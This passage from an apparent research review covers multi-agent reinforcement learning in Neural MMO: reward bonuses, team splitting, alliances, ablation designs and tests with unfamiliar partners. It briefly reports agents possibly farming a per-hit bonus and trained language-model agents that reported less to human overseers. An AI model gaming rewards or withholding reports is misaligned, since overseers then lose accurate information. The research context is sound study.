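| Shared Reward | Half of the reward shared among attackers | 608.8 | 668.3 |
| Coalition | Reward shared with nearby allies | 583.3 | 633.8 |
| Baseline | An agent's own kills | 556.3 | 571.6 |
| Egalitarian | Penalty for unequal experience | 552.8 | 551.8 |
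| Zero-Sum | Small transfers between competing agents | 534.4 | 539.7 |
| Territorial | Knights and archers keep to their own halves | 431.7 | 525.2 |

Teams rewarded for survival lasted 26 per cent longer than teams whose members earned reward for their own kills. The survival teams kept knights in front and archers behind, and did not attack especially often. However, game length is close to what their reward measures, so the comparison favours them. Their advantage almost disappeared when archers could break shields.

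The survival teams depended heavily on their knights. Removing one shortened games by 451.0 steps, compared with 37.1 for an archer. When only knights could break shields, rewarding agents for keeping teammates alive protected the two knights, whose loss would hurt the team most. That advantage came partly from the rules of the game, so the ranking may not hold in Neural MMO, where every agent has the same abilities.

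Focus fire, in which several agents attack the same target, was also associated with shorter games (correlation with game length: −0.759). This doesn't prove that focus fire was harmful, since teams in trouble may also concentrate their attacks. But a designer who rewards attacks and then measures success by how well agents attack could mistake a fragile team for a good one.

The paper gives no error bars for game length, so small gaps, such as the 3.5 steps between Baseline and Egalitarian, may be due to chance. Its game, with only four agents and no learning opponents, is also very different from one with 32 rival teams. Its clearest result is that different reward schemes produced different formations in the same game. The Coalition teams, for example, stayed in a tight mixed group when agents had limited vision, but not when they could see the whole map.

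### Checking what the bonus taught

A designer can start by gradually reducing the bonus to zero. In the example with five hits, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the acceptable added risk from 50 to 25 percentage points, and a bonus of 0.02 makes only 10 points acceptable. If fights add 15 points of risk and have no other benefit, agents should start to avoid them once the bonus falls below 0.03. Training has to continue for some time after the bonus reaches zero, because agents need experience to unlearn the habit of fighting.

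If agents still fight after the bonus reaches zero, they are no longer being rewarded directly for it. They may have found that fighting helps them survive, or they may keep fighting because everyone around them does. As in the coordination game, an early reward can lead agents to an equilibrium that they would not have reached otherwise. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) shows that a potential-based reward can change during training without changing the game's Nash equilibria. With an ordinary bonus per hit, the original incentives return only when the bonus reaches zero.

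The designer should also count hits that serve no purpose. A hit is suspect if the opponent survives, recovers its health, keeps its supplies and doesn't leave the contested food or water. A high number of hits per kill is a quick warning sign. If five hits kill an opponent but agents land 40 for every kill, they may be collecting the bonus from opponents that they let recover. Two enemies can both profit by trading hits and retreating to heal, if the risk is low enough.

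The published description of the 2021 agents doesn't rule this out. Pairs that fought other pairs may have been defending food, trying to eliminate rivals or collecting the bonus. Counts of kills and wasted hits would have helped distinguish these explanations.

To test whether the bonus improved survival, the designer can train some populations with it and others without it for the same length of time, then compare their lifetimes with the bonus switched off. Lifetimes in self-play can be misleading, so teams from both groups should also play in the same worlds against the same fixed opponents. If the teams trained with the bonus kill more but live no longer, the bonus led them to attack but didn't help them survive. This comparison measures the effect of the bonus under only one setting of the other rules. Testing every combination of the bonus, shared reward and the ban on attacking teammates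 takes eight conditions.

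## Telling cooperation from stable subgroups

Suarez and colleagues do not explain why their teams of four split into pairs. A simple model of a fight shows why the split is surprising.

### Four against two

Suppose every agent has 10 health, each attack removes 1 point, and all attacks in a time step land at once. Four agents meet a pair and all attack one enemy at a time. The first enemy dies in step 3 and the second in step 6. By then the pair has landed two hits per step for three steps and one per step for another three, or 9 hits. Even if every hit lands on the same agent, that agent survives with 1 health.

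Two against two is an even fight. If both pairs concentrate their attacks, each side loses an agent in step 5, and the survivors kill each other in step 15. Three agents would beat a pair, but the pair can kill one of them in step 6 by concentrating its attacks on that agent.

A team of four that stayed together could therefore defeat passing pairs without losing anyone. Fights in Neural MMO also depend on accuracy and attack style, but extra attackers still help. Fighting in pairs is not obviously best, so something else must have kept the teams from fighting as fours.

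### Why the teams might have split

There are at least four possible explanations, and the 2021 paper tested none of them.

Learning may have stopped at pairs because larger groups were too hard to discover. In the earlier example, two untrained teammates attacked the same target together about once in 800 steps. Four would do so about once in 1.3 million steps. The largest 2021 experiments collected about a billion observations, or 250 million steps for a team of four. An untrained team would attack together fewer than 200 times in that many steps. A group could also grow one member at a time, since a third agent would join an established pair by chance about once in 40 steps. But a shared reward gives that agent only a weak signal that joining was useful. If this explanation is right, clearer individual credit or longer training should produce larger groups.

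Limited vision could also have separated the teams. Agents start at the edge of the map, which has room for about 32 agents with fields of view that don't overlap, so teammates placed at random would usually start out of sight of each other. Even a team that starts together has to stay in contact without messages. If any two neighbours have a 90 per cent chance of keeping each other in sight during a journey, a chain of four, which needs three such links, stays intact only 73 per cent of the time. If limited vision did separate the teams, wider vision should lead to larger groups.

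The food supply may have made it sensible for agents to forage in pairs. If a patch of forest regrows 2 units of food per step and each agent needs 1, it can feed two agents indefinitely but not four. Splitting up to forage would then be good coordination under a shared reward. If this explanation is right, doubling the food in each patch should reduce the number of splits.

The attack bonus may have given the other two teammates too little reason to join. Killing an enemy with 10 health takes ten hits. With a private bonus of 0.1 per hit, two attackers earn 0.5 each, while four earn 0.25 each. If the bonus is averaged across the team, every member receives 0.25 whether two agents attack or four, so the other two can stay at the pool and still receive it. A bonus given only when at least three teammates hit the same enemy would test this explanation, although it would also reward the desired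 behaviour directly.

Splitting into small groups can also be a tactic. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes StarCraft II agents trained with a method that assigns credit to coalitions. In one battle, one unit drew all the enemy fire while two others killed an enemy. The units then formed new coalitions and repeated the manoeuvre. In another battle, six units split into three pairs and later regrouped to finish off the enemy. A designer who saw only the middle of that battle might have wrongly concluded that the team had broken up.

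### Training agents to be unsure of their friends

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) studied agents that have to find their own partners. His method, RUSP, changes how agents share reward during training and what they know about it.

At the start of each game, the program divides the agents into random groups. With five agents, it is equally likely to pick any of the seven possible combinations of group sizes, from one group of five to five single agents. Each agent receives random weights for its own reward and for the rewards of others in its group. These weights form a reward-sharing matrix like the one described earlier. Each agent's weights add up to 1, and agents outside its group have a weight of 0. For example, if agents A and B form a group and the program draws 0.9 for A's own reward and 0.6 for B's, it divides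 both numbers by their sum to give A weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The program draws B's weights separately, so B may value A's reward much more or less than A values B's.

The agents see only a noisy version of this matrix. For each agent and each relationship, the program picks a noise level between 0 and a maximum, σ_max, and adds random noise of that size to the weight the agent sees. The agent also sees the noise level, so it knows how far to trust the weight. Agent A may know almost exactly how much agent B values A's reward, while B knows almost nothing about A. Baker expected this imbalance to make agents watch how others behave and respond to it.

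For evaluation, Baker removed all reward sharing and noise. Each agent received only its own reward and knew this. If agents still helped each other, it was not because they received a share of their partner's reward.

The first test of randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP) was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with games of ten rounds on average. In each round, both agents gained 2 points if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it gained 4 and the other lost 2. Selfishly trained agents learned to defect every time. RUSP agents cooperated with each other but defected against a program that always defected, so they had learned to reciprocate rather than to cooperate unconditionally.

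Uncertainty was important to this result. When agents shared reward almost equally within their groups and knew the weights exactly, reciprocity never emerged, probably because an agent that knows who its teammates are does not need to judge them by their behaviour. The uncertainty also had to differ between agents. When they all saw the same noisy weights, they learned to defect every time.

Team experiments usually share rewards equally within known teams. But this result comes from a two-player game, so it does not show that a lack of uncertainty caused the 2021 pairs. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a related effect with a different method. Agents trained against a varied pool of co-players learned to work out during a game whom they were facing, which led them to cooperate. Without varied co-players, agents had no incentive to learn this.

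In a three-player version of Baker's game, two agents played at a time while the third watched. RUSP agents usually treated an unfamiliar player according to what they had seen it do to others. They were less reliable at remembering an earlier partner. In some training runs, they cooperated up to 60 per cent more with a partner that had cooperated with them than with a defector, but only when they often played against older versions of themselves in training.

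### Lasting pairs and an excluded agent

Baker then tested team formation in Prisoner's Buddy, a game for five agents. In each round, an agent chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other receive 2 points each. If Alice chooses Bob and he doesn't choose her, she loses 2 points and he gains 1. An agent that chooses nobody gets 0 for its choice.

An untrained agent has good reason to sit out. If all five agents choose at random, Alice's choice is mutual only a quarter of the time, and she loses an average of 1 point by making it. Even an agent in an established pair can gain by switching partners. If Eve offers to choose Alice while Bob keeps choosing her, Alice can switch and receive 2 points from the new pair plus 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, which is 1 more than she gets by staying.

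The selfish agents formed no teams and averaged a reward of 0. RUSP agents split into pairs that often lasted for most of the game. Higher uncertainty made the pairs more stable, as did dividing the agents into separate groups during training instead of giving every agent a random share in everyone else's reward. However, the rules allow only mutual pairs, so the game cannot explain why teams of four would split into twos.

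Oasis is closer to Neural MMO. Three agents move around an arena, where they can eat food or attack each other. Each agent starts with 20 health and loses 1 per step, while the single food source supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 health per step, enough for two agents but not three. An attack removes 5 health. Agents earn 1 point for each step they stay alive and lose 100 points when they die. A dead agent returns at the edge of the arena after 100 steps.

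Two agents can keep the food for themselves by driving off the third. But if one of them is injured in the fight, the other may be tempted to side with the returning agent, which has full health. To find out whether alliances lasted, Baker measured how unevenly deaths fell on the three agents:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is agent i's share of the deaths in a game. With natural logarithms, H is 1.10 if the agents die equally often. If one suffers 90 per cent of the deaths and the others 5 per cent each, H falls to 0.39.

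Deaths among selfish agents were fairly evenly spread. With σ_max set to 1, one RUSP agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had formed a lasting alliance. RUSP agents died less often overall and earned a higher average reward than selfish agents, but the alliance left the third agent much worse off than its rivals.

Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary and says that RUSP is "not a silver bullet". Agents trained in fixed teams, with two against one, controlled the food more consistently and earned more reward than RUSP agents, so RUSP agents had not learned the best available strategy. All his experiments used small groups, and he left larger ones to future work.

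Training in Oasis took a lot of computation. A thousand training iterations required about 3.8 million games, and the experiment used eight graphics cards and 2,000 processors for about half a day, or about 24,000 processor-hours for three agents. By comparison, five days on the 32 processor cores used for Neural MMO is 3,840 processor-hours.

### Alliances against a third player

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) formalise the difficulty of forming alliances. In an alliance dilemma, two players would do better by working together against the others, but each is tempted to betray its ally or afraid of being betrayed. The researchers generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions each, and 54 per cent contained such a dilemma.

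In a game called Gifting, three players start with five chips each. On every turn, a player gives one of its own chips to another player or throws it away. The players with the most chips at the end share a prize of 1. If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third of the prize. Two players that exchange chips get half each and leave the third player with nothing, but a player that accepts gifts without returning them can win the whole prize.

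Agents that learned independently soon stopped giving, and the games ended in three-way draws. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied a second agent's gifts, the second agent learned to give, and the two shared the prize. Binding contracts had a similar effect. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shut out a third that couldn't. In a later version, agents still learned to form alliances even though they could break a contract by giving up 1 point, but during training the system sometimes had to make them offer contracts.

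Hughes and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning could not produce the necessary reciprocity from scratch. Baker's agents formed pairs without contracts, but they had trained with changing rewards in a different game. In both studies, pairs worked well together at a third agent's expense. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that a language model agent with no such training, competing for computing time, planned an alliance with one rival that would have left no cheap hours for the other.

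An alliance dilemma is less likely within a Neural MMO team because its members share reward. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a shared objective removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem. That is true only if the agents share everything that matters to them, including the risks of a fight. Agents from different teams face a dilemma much like the one in Gifting when forming an alliance.

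### Measuring what the groups do

No single number can distinguish general cooperation from a stable subgroup. The following measures are useful together, but each can be misleading:

| Measure | What to record | What can be mistaken for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Partner persistence | How often an agent's closest teammate is the same 50 steps later | Two agents heading for the same food |
| Role differences | Each teammate's share of attacks and foraging | Free-riding or different starting positions |
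| Who bears the deaths | How evenly deaths or lifetimes are spread | Exclusion of a third agent, or chance |
| Population welfare | Average and shortest lifetimes of all agents | Agents that avoid each other |
| Partner swap | Change in lifetimes and joint attacks after replacing one partner | A strong newcomer that needs no help |

The designer should compare partner persistence with chance. In a team of four, an agent whose closest teammate was chosen at random each time would keep the same one a third of the time. The designer should also check whether partners belong to the same assigned team, since only 3 of an agent's 127 possible partners do. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 agents that exchanged opinions and learned whom to trust. Under some conditions, the agents split into two camps unrelated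 to their assigned labels.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies factions among language-model agents only when agents favour others with the same label and the network of interactions divides along those labels. For Neural MMO, the designer could record who joins whose attacks. If agents mostly help teammates but the network splits each team into two separate pairs, the team reward has influenced whom they help without uniting the team.

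A lasting pair may be stable because neither agent has a better alternative. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tests stability by checking whether any agent would prefer to join another coalition or work alone. In a survival game, the designer could move one agent to the other pair, or make a group of three, and compare the agent's returns. Passing this test shows only that no agent gains by leaving, not that the arrangement is good for the population. For example, throwing away every chip in Gifting is also stable.

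Keeping the same partner isn't always an advantage. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated and fought in a four-player conquest game. Agents instructed to deal with only one opponent won 16.7 per cent of games, compared with 22.2 per cent for agents free to change partners. These agents followed prompts and did not learn from rewards, but the result is a reason not to measure cooperation only by how long partnerships last.

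Role differences are easy to overinterpret. If A fights while B eats, B may be waiting to replace A or free-riding. The designer can test this by removing A's supplies and seeing whether B takes over. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Yan, 2025) reports hierarchies among agents trained to push a box together, but these depended partly on the environment and the networks' initial settings. The 2021 agents all used the same network, so any roles must have come from differences in what they observed and remembered. Swapping their starting positions would show whether their roles depend on where they start.

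Uneven deaths can also arise by chance. If three deaths fall at random on three agents, the agent that dies most suffers 63 per cent of them on average. Oasis agents return after dying, so the same agent can die many times. Where dead agents do not return, each can die only once, so the designer should compare lifetimes instead. Even clear exclusion does not prove that the remaining agents would cooperate elsewhere. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, in its prisoner's dilemma, ostracism strengthened cooperation that agents had already learned but could not create it alone.

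Designers can use population welfare to tell whether a group succeeds at others' expense, but only if they look beyond the average. In Gifting, the total prize is always 1, so the average is the same whether or not an alliance forms. In Oasis, the average improves when two agents exclude the third. The shortest lifetime or lowest reward is more informative in both games.

Cooperation within a group can also increase without extending to outsiders. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained groups of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. But cooperation did not improve uniformly in separate tests, and reports to human overseers declined in two of three scenarios. Agents still almost always refused harmful actions. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because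 training did not reward it, but they did not test this.

Swapping partners is the most direct test of whether cooperation depends on a particular relationship. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents from one training run that raced without collisions because they had adapted to each other. The policies completed only about 60 per cent of races against copies of themselves. If all agents share one network, replacing agent A's partner B with another agent changes the partner's memory but not its policy. This swap can therefore show whether A relies on its history with B, but testing whether A can cooperate with an unfamiliar policy requires a partner from a separate training run.

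For teams that have split into pairs, the designer should add a rescue test, in which an enemy team attacks C and D while A and B are close enough to help. The designer records how often A and B attack those enemies, then repeats the scene with two outsiders in place of C and D. If A and B respond equally often, they are probably attacking whoever is nearby. If they respond mainly when C and D are attacked, the team still works as a group of four even though it usually travels in pairs.

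### An ablation with eight conditions

A full ablation of the 2021 setup would compare these eight conditions:

| Condition | Shared reward | Teammate combat | Attack bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | On | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | Off | Off | Off |
| 4 | Off | On | On |
| 5 | On | Off | Off |
| 6 | On | On | On |
| 7 | Off | Off | On |
| 8 (2021 setup) | On | Off | On |

When shared reward is off, agents keep their team labels and starting positions but receive only their own rewards. The map, food, vision, training time and size of the bonus stay the same throughout. The designer also has to decide in advance whether teammates share the bonus when shared reward is on.

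The main outcome could be the share of fights in which exactly two teammates attack the same enemy, along with the shares for one, three and four. Different patterns would support different explanations:

| Where pairs are common | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All eight conditions | Food, vision or another feature common to all runs |
| 4, 6, 7 and 8 | The bonus draws agents to the same targets |
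| 2, 5, 6 and 8 | Shared reward makes teammates worth helping |
| 3, 5, 7 and 8 | Agents stay near teammates that cannot hurt them |
| 7 and 8 | The ban and the bonus are enough without shared reward |
| 8 only | Pairs need all three measures |

If condition 5 produces groups of four and condition 8 produces pairs, the bonus probably splits teams that would otherwise stay together. If agents in condition 2 hardly fight, that would fit Suarez and colleagues' statement that they needed both additions to learn anything significant. But if condition 5 or 6 works as well as condition 8, one of the additions was unnecessary.

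The designer should examine individual conditions as well as averages. Suppose that pairs account for 60 per cent of fights in condition 8, which combines the attack bonus, shared reward and the ban, and 10 per cent in each of the other seven conditions. Each of the three factors then has an effect only when the other two are present. The averages don't show this. Pairs account for an average of 22.5 per cent of fights across the four conditions with the attack bonus and 10 per cent across the four without it, so the bonus appears to add 12.5 percentage points on its own. The same calculation gives 12.5 points for shared reward and for the ban.

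After training, all eight populations should play under the same rules, without the bonus and against the same opponents. A second evaluation should allow attacks on teammates, to test trust. Five training runs per condition would make 40 runs, which would take 40 to 200 days on a single graphics card at the speed of the 2021 experiments.

If pairs appear in all eight conditions, the next step is to vary food and vision separately, then try teams of two, three and six. The best team size may depend on the number of jobs. If pairs become groups of four when food is plentiful, that would suggest scarcity was causing the agents to pair up. If teams of six also split into pairs despite plentiful food and wide vision, the designer should examine more closely the learning signal and the number of agents needed for a successful attack.

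## Testing with unfamiliar partners, opponents and maps

An ablation can show which rewards and rules lead agents to pair up, but not whether the same agents would cooperate with partners from another training run. Agents that learn together can score well by adopting conventions that work only because their partners share them.

### Crossing two separately trained teams

In the earlier guarding example, a team of two earned 10 points if one agent guarded the pool and the other gathered food, 6 if both guarded and 4 if both gathered. Suppose that agents in training run X learned that whichever agent is nearer the pool guards it, while agents in run Y learned that the nearer agent gathers. Mixing the two runs gives these team rewards:

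| | Farther agent from X | Farther agent from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer agent from X | 10 | 6 |
| Nearer agent from Y | 4 | 10 |

Agents trained in the same run earn the maximum score together. Pairs from different runs average 5 points, less than the 7.5 that two agents choosing at random would average. The two runs' conventions are equally good, so more training within either run would not fix the problem. A designer needs agents from at least two separate runs to notice it.

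An agent can recover from a mismatch in conventions by watching its partner. If an agent from X plays ten rounds with a partner from Y and switches to the other convention after the first round, the pair averages 9.5 points. But an agent that has only played with copies of itself has had no reason to learn to switch.

Low scores among copies can also mislead, because average reward can fall while policies improve.

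### The 2022 competitions

Public competitions have tested Neural MMO agents on new maps and against opponents from other developers. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes one held at the 2022 IJCAI conference. In the main track, 16 teams of eight agents, each team controlled by a different entry, competed on randomly generated maps. Teams could earn up to 21 points for each of four tasks: exploring, building up foraging skills, acquiring equipment and defeating other players. The team with the most points after 1,024 steps, out of a maximum of 84, won.

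The organizers ranked entries with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from match results, and had each entry play about 1,000 matches in the final evaluation. They did not rank by average score because it depends on the opponents. Suppose entry A scores 80 against weak teams and 20 against strong ones, while entry B scores 50 against both. If they meet equal numbers of each, their averages are the same, although B is more robust.

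The competition received 1,679 submissions. Six entrants convincingly beat the organizers' strongest trained team. The top five used methods ranging from hand-written rules to pure reinforcement learning. Hand-written programs worked sooner, but learning agents eventually overtook them, and did so earlier when the opponents were stronger. Some entrants did well against the organizers' teams but fell behind against other participants, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

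However, the competition was a poor test of cooperation between separate agents, because the organizers pooled all eight teammates' observations and gave them to a single policy. Chen and colleagues relaxed the usual limit on what each agent can see to get stronger policies. Eight agents that spread out can see up to eight times as much of the map as one. A policy that sees all of this and directs all eight agents doesn't have to guess what a teammate will do, so its success is evidence of good central control.

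The scoring did not require much cooperation either. A team received full points for a task if a single member completed it, so one very capable agent could in principle have earned all 84 points. Four entries with different strengths scored close to 68.79. One was good at defeating players but had poor equipment, while another was strong at foraging and equipment.

*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) reports on a second competition that year, again with 16 teams of eight and pooled observations. It used a newer version of the game with trading and a deadly fog that closed in from the edges. The team that survived longest earned 10 points, the next 6, and so on down to 0. Teams earned another half point for each agent they defeated.

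Here too, testing against fixed opponents made entrants look stronger than they were. Against scripted teams, 22 entrants won all ten of their games, but only three did so against teams trained with reinforcement learning. The winner, realikun, came first in every track, but most entrants' rankings changed with the opponents. Learning agents generally finished ahead of scripted ones, and an entry trained to imitate other agents came fifth.

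Realikun fought more than most teams. Liu and colleagues suggest that cautious teams left aggressive ones free to grow stronger before fighting became unavoidable. If so, the strategy succeeded partly because its opponents were cautious, and it might do worse against equally aggressive teams. The score also had the same weakness as rewarding everyone for the best member's result. It counted a team as alive until its last member died, so a team could lose seven agents and still earn the full 10 points.

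### Individual tasks in 2023

The next competition dropped teamwork and gave each agent its own task at the start of a game, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*). Entrants could train on 1,297 tasks, and the organizers tested the agents on 63 mostly harder ones. Only 2.1 per cent of the test tasks matched a training task exactly.

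For the final evaluation, nine entries each controlled 14 agents in the same world, on 256 maps that the organizers had held back. Before that, each entry had played in a world where it controlled all 128 agents. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Entry | Among its own copies | Among other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09 | 25.21 |
| Yao Feng | 16.56 | 24.88 |
| Saidinesh | 10.65 | 12.56 |
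| Baseline | 5.98 | 6.39 |

After eight hours of training on one graphics card, the best entry completed almost four times as many tasks as the organizers' baseline. The organizers declared the top two entries joint winners. Both did much better among other entries than among copies of themselves. Choe and colleagues explain that a strong policy faces stronger opponents when it controls all of them. The earlier evaluation also used only four maps, which may account for part of the gap.

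Both winners used PPO with changes to the network's inputs and the rewards, and trained on more than a thousand maps. They also disabled the actions for giving items and gold to other agents. The Takeru team did this because teamwork didn't matter in this competition. The winners' results are good evidence of generalization to new tasks, maps and opponents, but not of generalization to new partners. Survival was also a large part of success. Across 86 submissions, the rankings by average lifespan and by completed tasks had a correlation of 0.91.

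### One policy for several games

*Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* tested whether one policy could learn several versions of Neural MMO. Unlike agents in the 2022 entries, its agents acted only on their own observations, so the team games required separate agents to coordinate. The environment also labelled teams and blocked attacks on teammates.

The researchers trained a specialist policy for each game and a generalist on all the games in a set. In the full version of Neural MMO, the generalist beat the specialists in individual survival and in team battle, even with less training on those games. The generalist and the specialist did about equally well on the 2023 competition tasks. With simplified rules, the generalist won in four of five games and matched the specialist in the fifth, Sandwich.

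Practice in other games therefore seems to have helped. But the comparison counted only experience in the game being tested. The generalist trained for 400 million steps in total and each specialist for about 100 million, so the result does not show that general training takes fewer steps overall. The researchers also tested the generalist only on kinds of games it had practised. They had expected a policy to master at most one game and were surprised that transfer worked at all with so few games.

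Even the best policy completed less than 16 per cent of the competition tasks. The researchers saw "compelling team behaviors" in their own games, yet wrote in 2024 that the best Neural MMO agents could not "reach high levels or play effectively as a team". That judgement is now two years old, and no later Neural MMO competition results appear to have been published. It also concerns small networks. Choe and colleagues put capable Neural MMO models at a few million to a few tens of millions of parameters, so the judgement shouldn't be extended to larger or newer systems.

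### Cooperating without practice

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of developing agents that can cooperate with new teammates without prior coordination. The agent can't train with its teammates or agree on roles beforehand, and its designer can't change how they behave. All the agents have the shared task as a goal, although some may have additional goals that don't conflict with it. A Neural MMO team with a team spirit of 0.5 may fall outside this definition, because an agent can sometimes gain by letting a teammate die.

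Zero-shot coordination is a special case in which all agents receive identical rewards. Researchers train separate populations in the same game and measure how well agents from one population cooperate with agents from another, as in the table that crossed runs X and Y. According to Mirsky and colleagues, earlier studies found that methods for training whole teams often produce agents that get good results together but play poorly with unseen teammates.

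A common approach is to give the agent a set of possible partner types and let it work out which one it has met. Suppose an agent considers conventions X and Y equally likely and assumes that partners follow their convention 90 per cent of the time. If its new partner is nearer the pool and gathers, the probability of Y rises to 90 per cent. A second such observation raises it to nearly 99 per cent.

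This works only if the partner resembles one of the types. A partner that always gathers would fit Y when it is nearer the pool and X when it is farther away, so evidence for one type would keep cancelling evidence for the other. Newer methods avoid a fixed list of types by training a network to summarize a partner's behaviour as a set of numbers, which the policy uses to choose its actions.

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the same idea to language models with a benchmark in which models have to adapt to each other in ordinary language, without shared training or an agreed way of communicating.

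### Several trained agents among strangers

Most research on ad hoc teamwork studies one trained agent in a team of unfamiliar partners. Replacing one member of a Neural MMO team, though, leaves three familiar agents working with one unfamiliar partner. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies the broader problem, in which the number of trained agents varies from game to game.

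A simple game shows why copying a good single agent isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. In Neural MMO, this could represent a pool that needs exactly one guard. Each unfamiliar partner chooses 1 with probability 1/3.

With one trained agent and two strangers, the team wins 4/9 of its games, whatever the trained agent does. With two trained agents and one stranger, two copies that choose independently with the same probability still win at most 4/9. But if one trained agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. Agents can't learn this division of labour by training with two strangers. An agent trained that way could even learn to always choose 1, and two copies of it would never win.

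The researchers then tested their learning method, POAM, in a predator-prey game and four StarCraft II battles. POAM trains each agent to predict what its teammates see and do, using only the agent's own observations. This produces a summary of its teammates' behavior, which the agent's policy uses to adapt to them. As partners, the researchers used teams trained with five standard algorithms, including VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. They confirmed that these teams had incompatible conventions, even when trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds.

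With partners from training, POAM achieved higher final returns than all the alternatives in three of the five tasks. In the other two, a version without the prediction network eventually caught up. Both versions did worse with teams from new training runs. POAM kept a clear advantage in three tasks and a smaller one in the other two, based on five trials.

Modelling partners therefore reduced the drop in performance with unfamiliar partners but did not eliminate it. The test was fairly mild, because the new partners had learned the same tasks with the same algorithms. Results were similar with partners trained by algorithms not used in POAM's training. In all of these experiments, the prey or enemy army followed a fixed policy, so they did not test unfamiliar opponents.

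Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. They divide a team's value into a part that comes from cooperation among trained agents and a part that involves strangers. In a team of four with two trained agents, 12 of the 15 possible groups of one or more agents include a stranger, and training that considers only the trained agents leaves out all 12.

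One method assigns credit with rules based on the Shapley value, which divides a group's reward according to what each member adds to every possible subgroup. In the reported experiments, adding these rules to POAM and to a simpler algorithm sped up learning and improved results with unseen partners. Dropping one of the rules improved performance in some settings, so the practical gains don't depend on the full set, even though the Shapley value is derived from all of them.

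### Melting Pot and agents with conflicting interests

Ad hoc teamwork assumes a common task, but a Neural MMO agent also meets outsiders it might share a pool with or fight. Melting Pot, a suite of games first published in 2021, tests agents in such situations. Researchers train agents in a game, then place them among unfamiliar agents that the suite provides. Wang and colleagues say the suite concentrates on mixed-motive games and mostly measures utilitarian welfare, the sum of a group's rewards.

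A designer who borrows this method for Neural MMO has to decide whose rewards to count. Suppose four trained agents meet four strangers at a pool. If they all share it, each agent earns 5 points. If the trained agents drive the strangers away, the trained agents earn 7 each and the strangers earn 1 each. The trained agents' total rises from 20 to 28, while the total for everyone falls from 40 to 32. A score that counts only the trained agents' rewards would therefore favor driving the strangers away.

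An agent's performance also depends on the mix of agents around it. In Cleanup, an agent that only picks apples does well among five that are willing to clean the river, but if all six only picked apples, there would be almost none to pick. Testing trained agents both as a minority and as a majority shows whether they can maintain cooperation or only benefit from it.

### A test in four stages

A designer testing a Neural MMO team of four can introduce unfamiliar maps, opponents and partners one at a time. If all three changed at once, the designer could not tell which had caused a bad result.

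| Stage | What changes | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maps | The agents did not just memorize particular places |
| 2 | Opponents | Their tactics work against more than their own copies |
| 3 | One teammate | Three familiar agents can work with a stranger |
| 4 | Three teammates | One agent can cooperate without familiar partners |

In the first stage, the designer keeps the same teammates and opponents and compares scores on training maps with scores on maps held back from training. New maps from the same generator may have similar distances between food and water, so some test maps should have food farther from water or fewer pools.

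In the second stage, the team plays against a fixed set of opponents it has never played before. Chen and colleagues released 20 competition entries for this purpose, some aggressive and some cautious, but they were written for an older version of the game and for pooled observations. The designer should report results for each opponent separately, since a good average can hide a complete failure against one style. This stage doesn't test how well the team's members cooperate with new partners, because they can still rely on their private conventions.

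The replacement in the third stage must come from a separate training run and be competent in its own team. Otherwise, a drop in performance might only mean that the newcomer is weak. Suppose that agents from run X live for 200 steps on average in their own team and agents from run Y for 160. If cooperation were equally good in a mixed team, three agents from X and one from Y might be expected to average

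(3 × 200 + 160)/4 = 190 steps.

An average of 150 would suggest a coordination problem. This is only a rough guide, since one weak agent can lower a team's performance by more than its share. The designer should also check for joint attacks and rescues, because four agents that avoid each other may survive as long as four that cooperate.

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues average their results over every possible mix of two teams, with 128 games per mix. Teams of four can be mixed in three ways, so each pair of training runs requires 384 games. Five runs make ten pairs, for a total of 3,840 games. The designer should keep the results for each mix separate, because an average could hide the difference between playing with one unfamiliar teammate and playing with three.

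In the fourth stage, the tested agent joins three agents it has never trained with. These three should come from different training runs, because partners from the same run could rely on their shared conventions and succeed with little help from the tested agent. Passing with many such groups is the strongest evidence from the four stages that the agent can cooperate with new partners in this game. It doesn't show that the agent can cooperate on other tasks, which the designer would have to vary separately.

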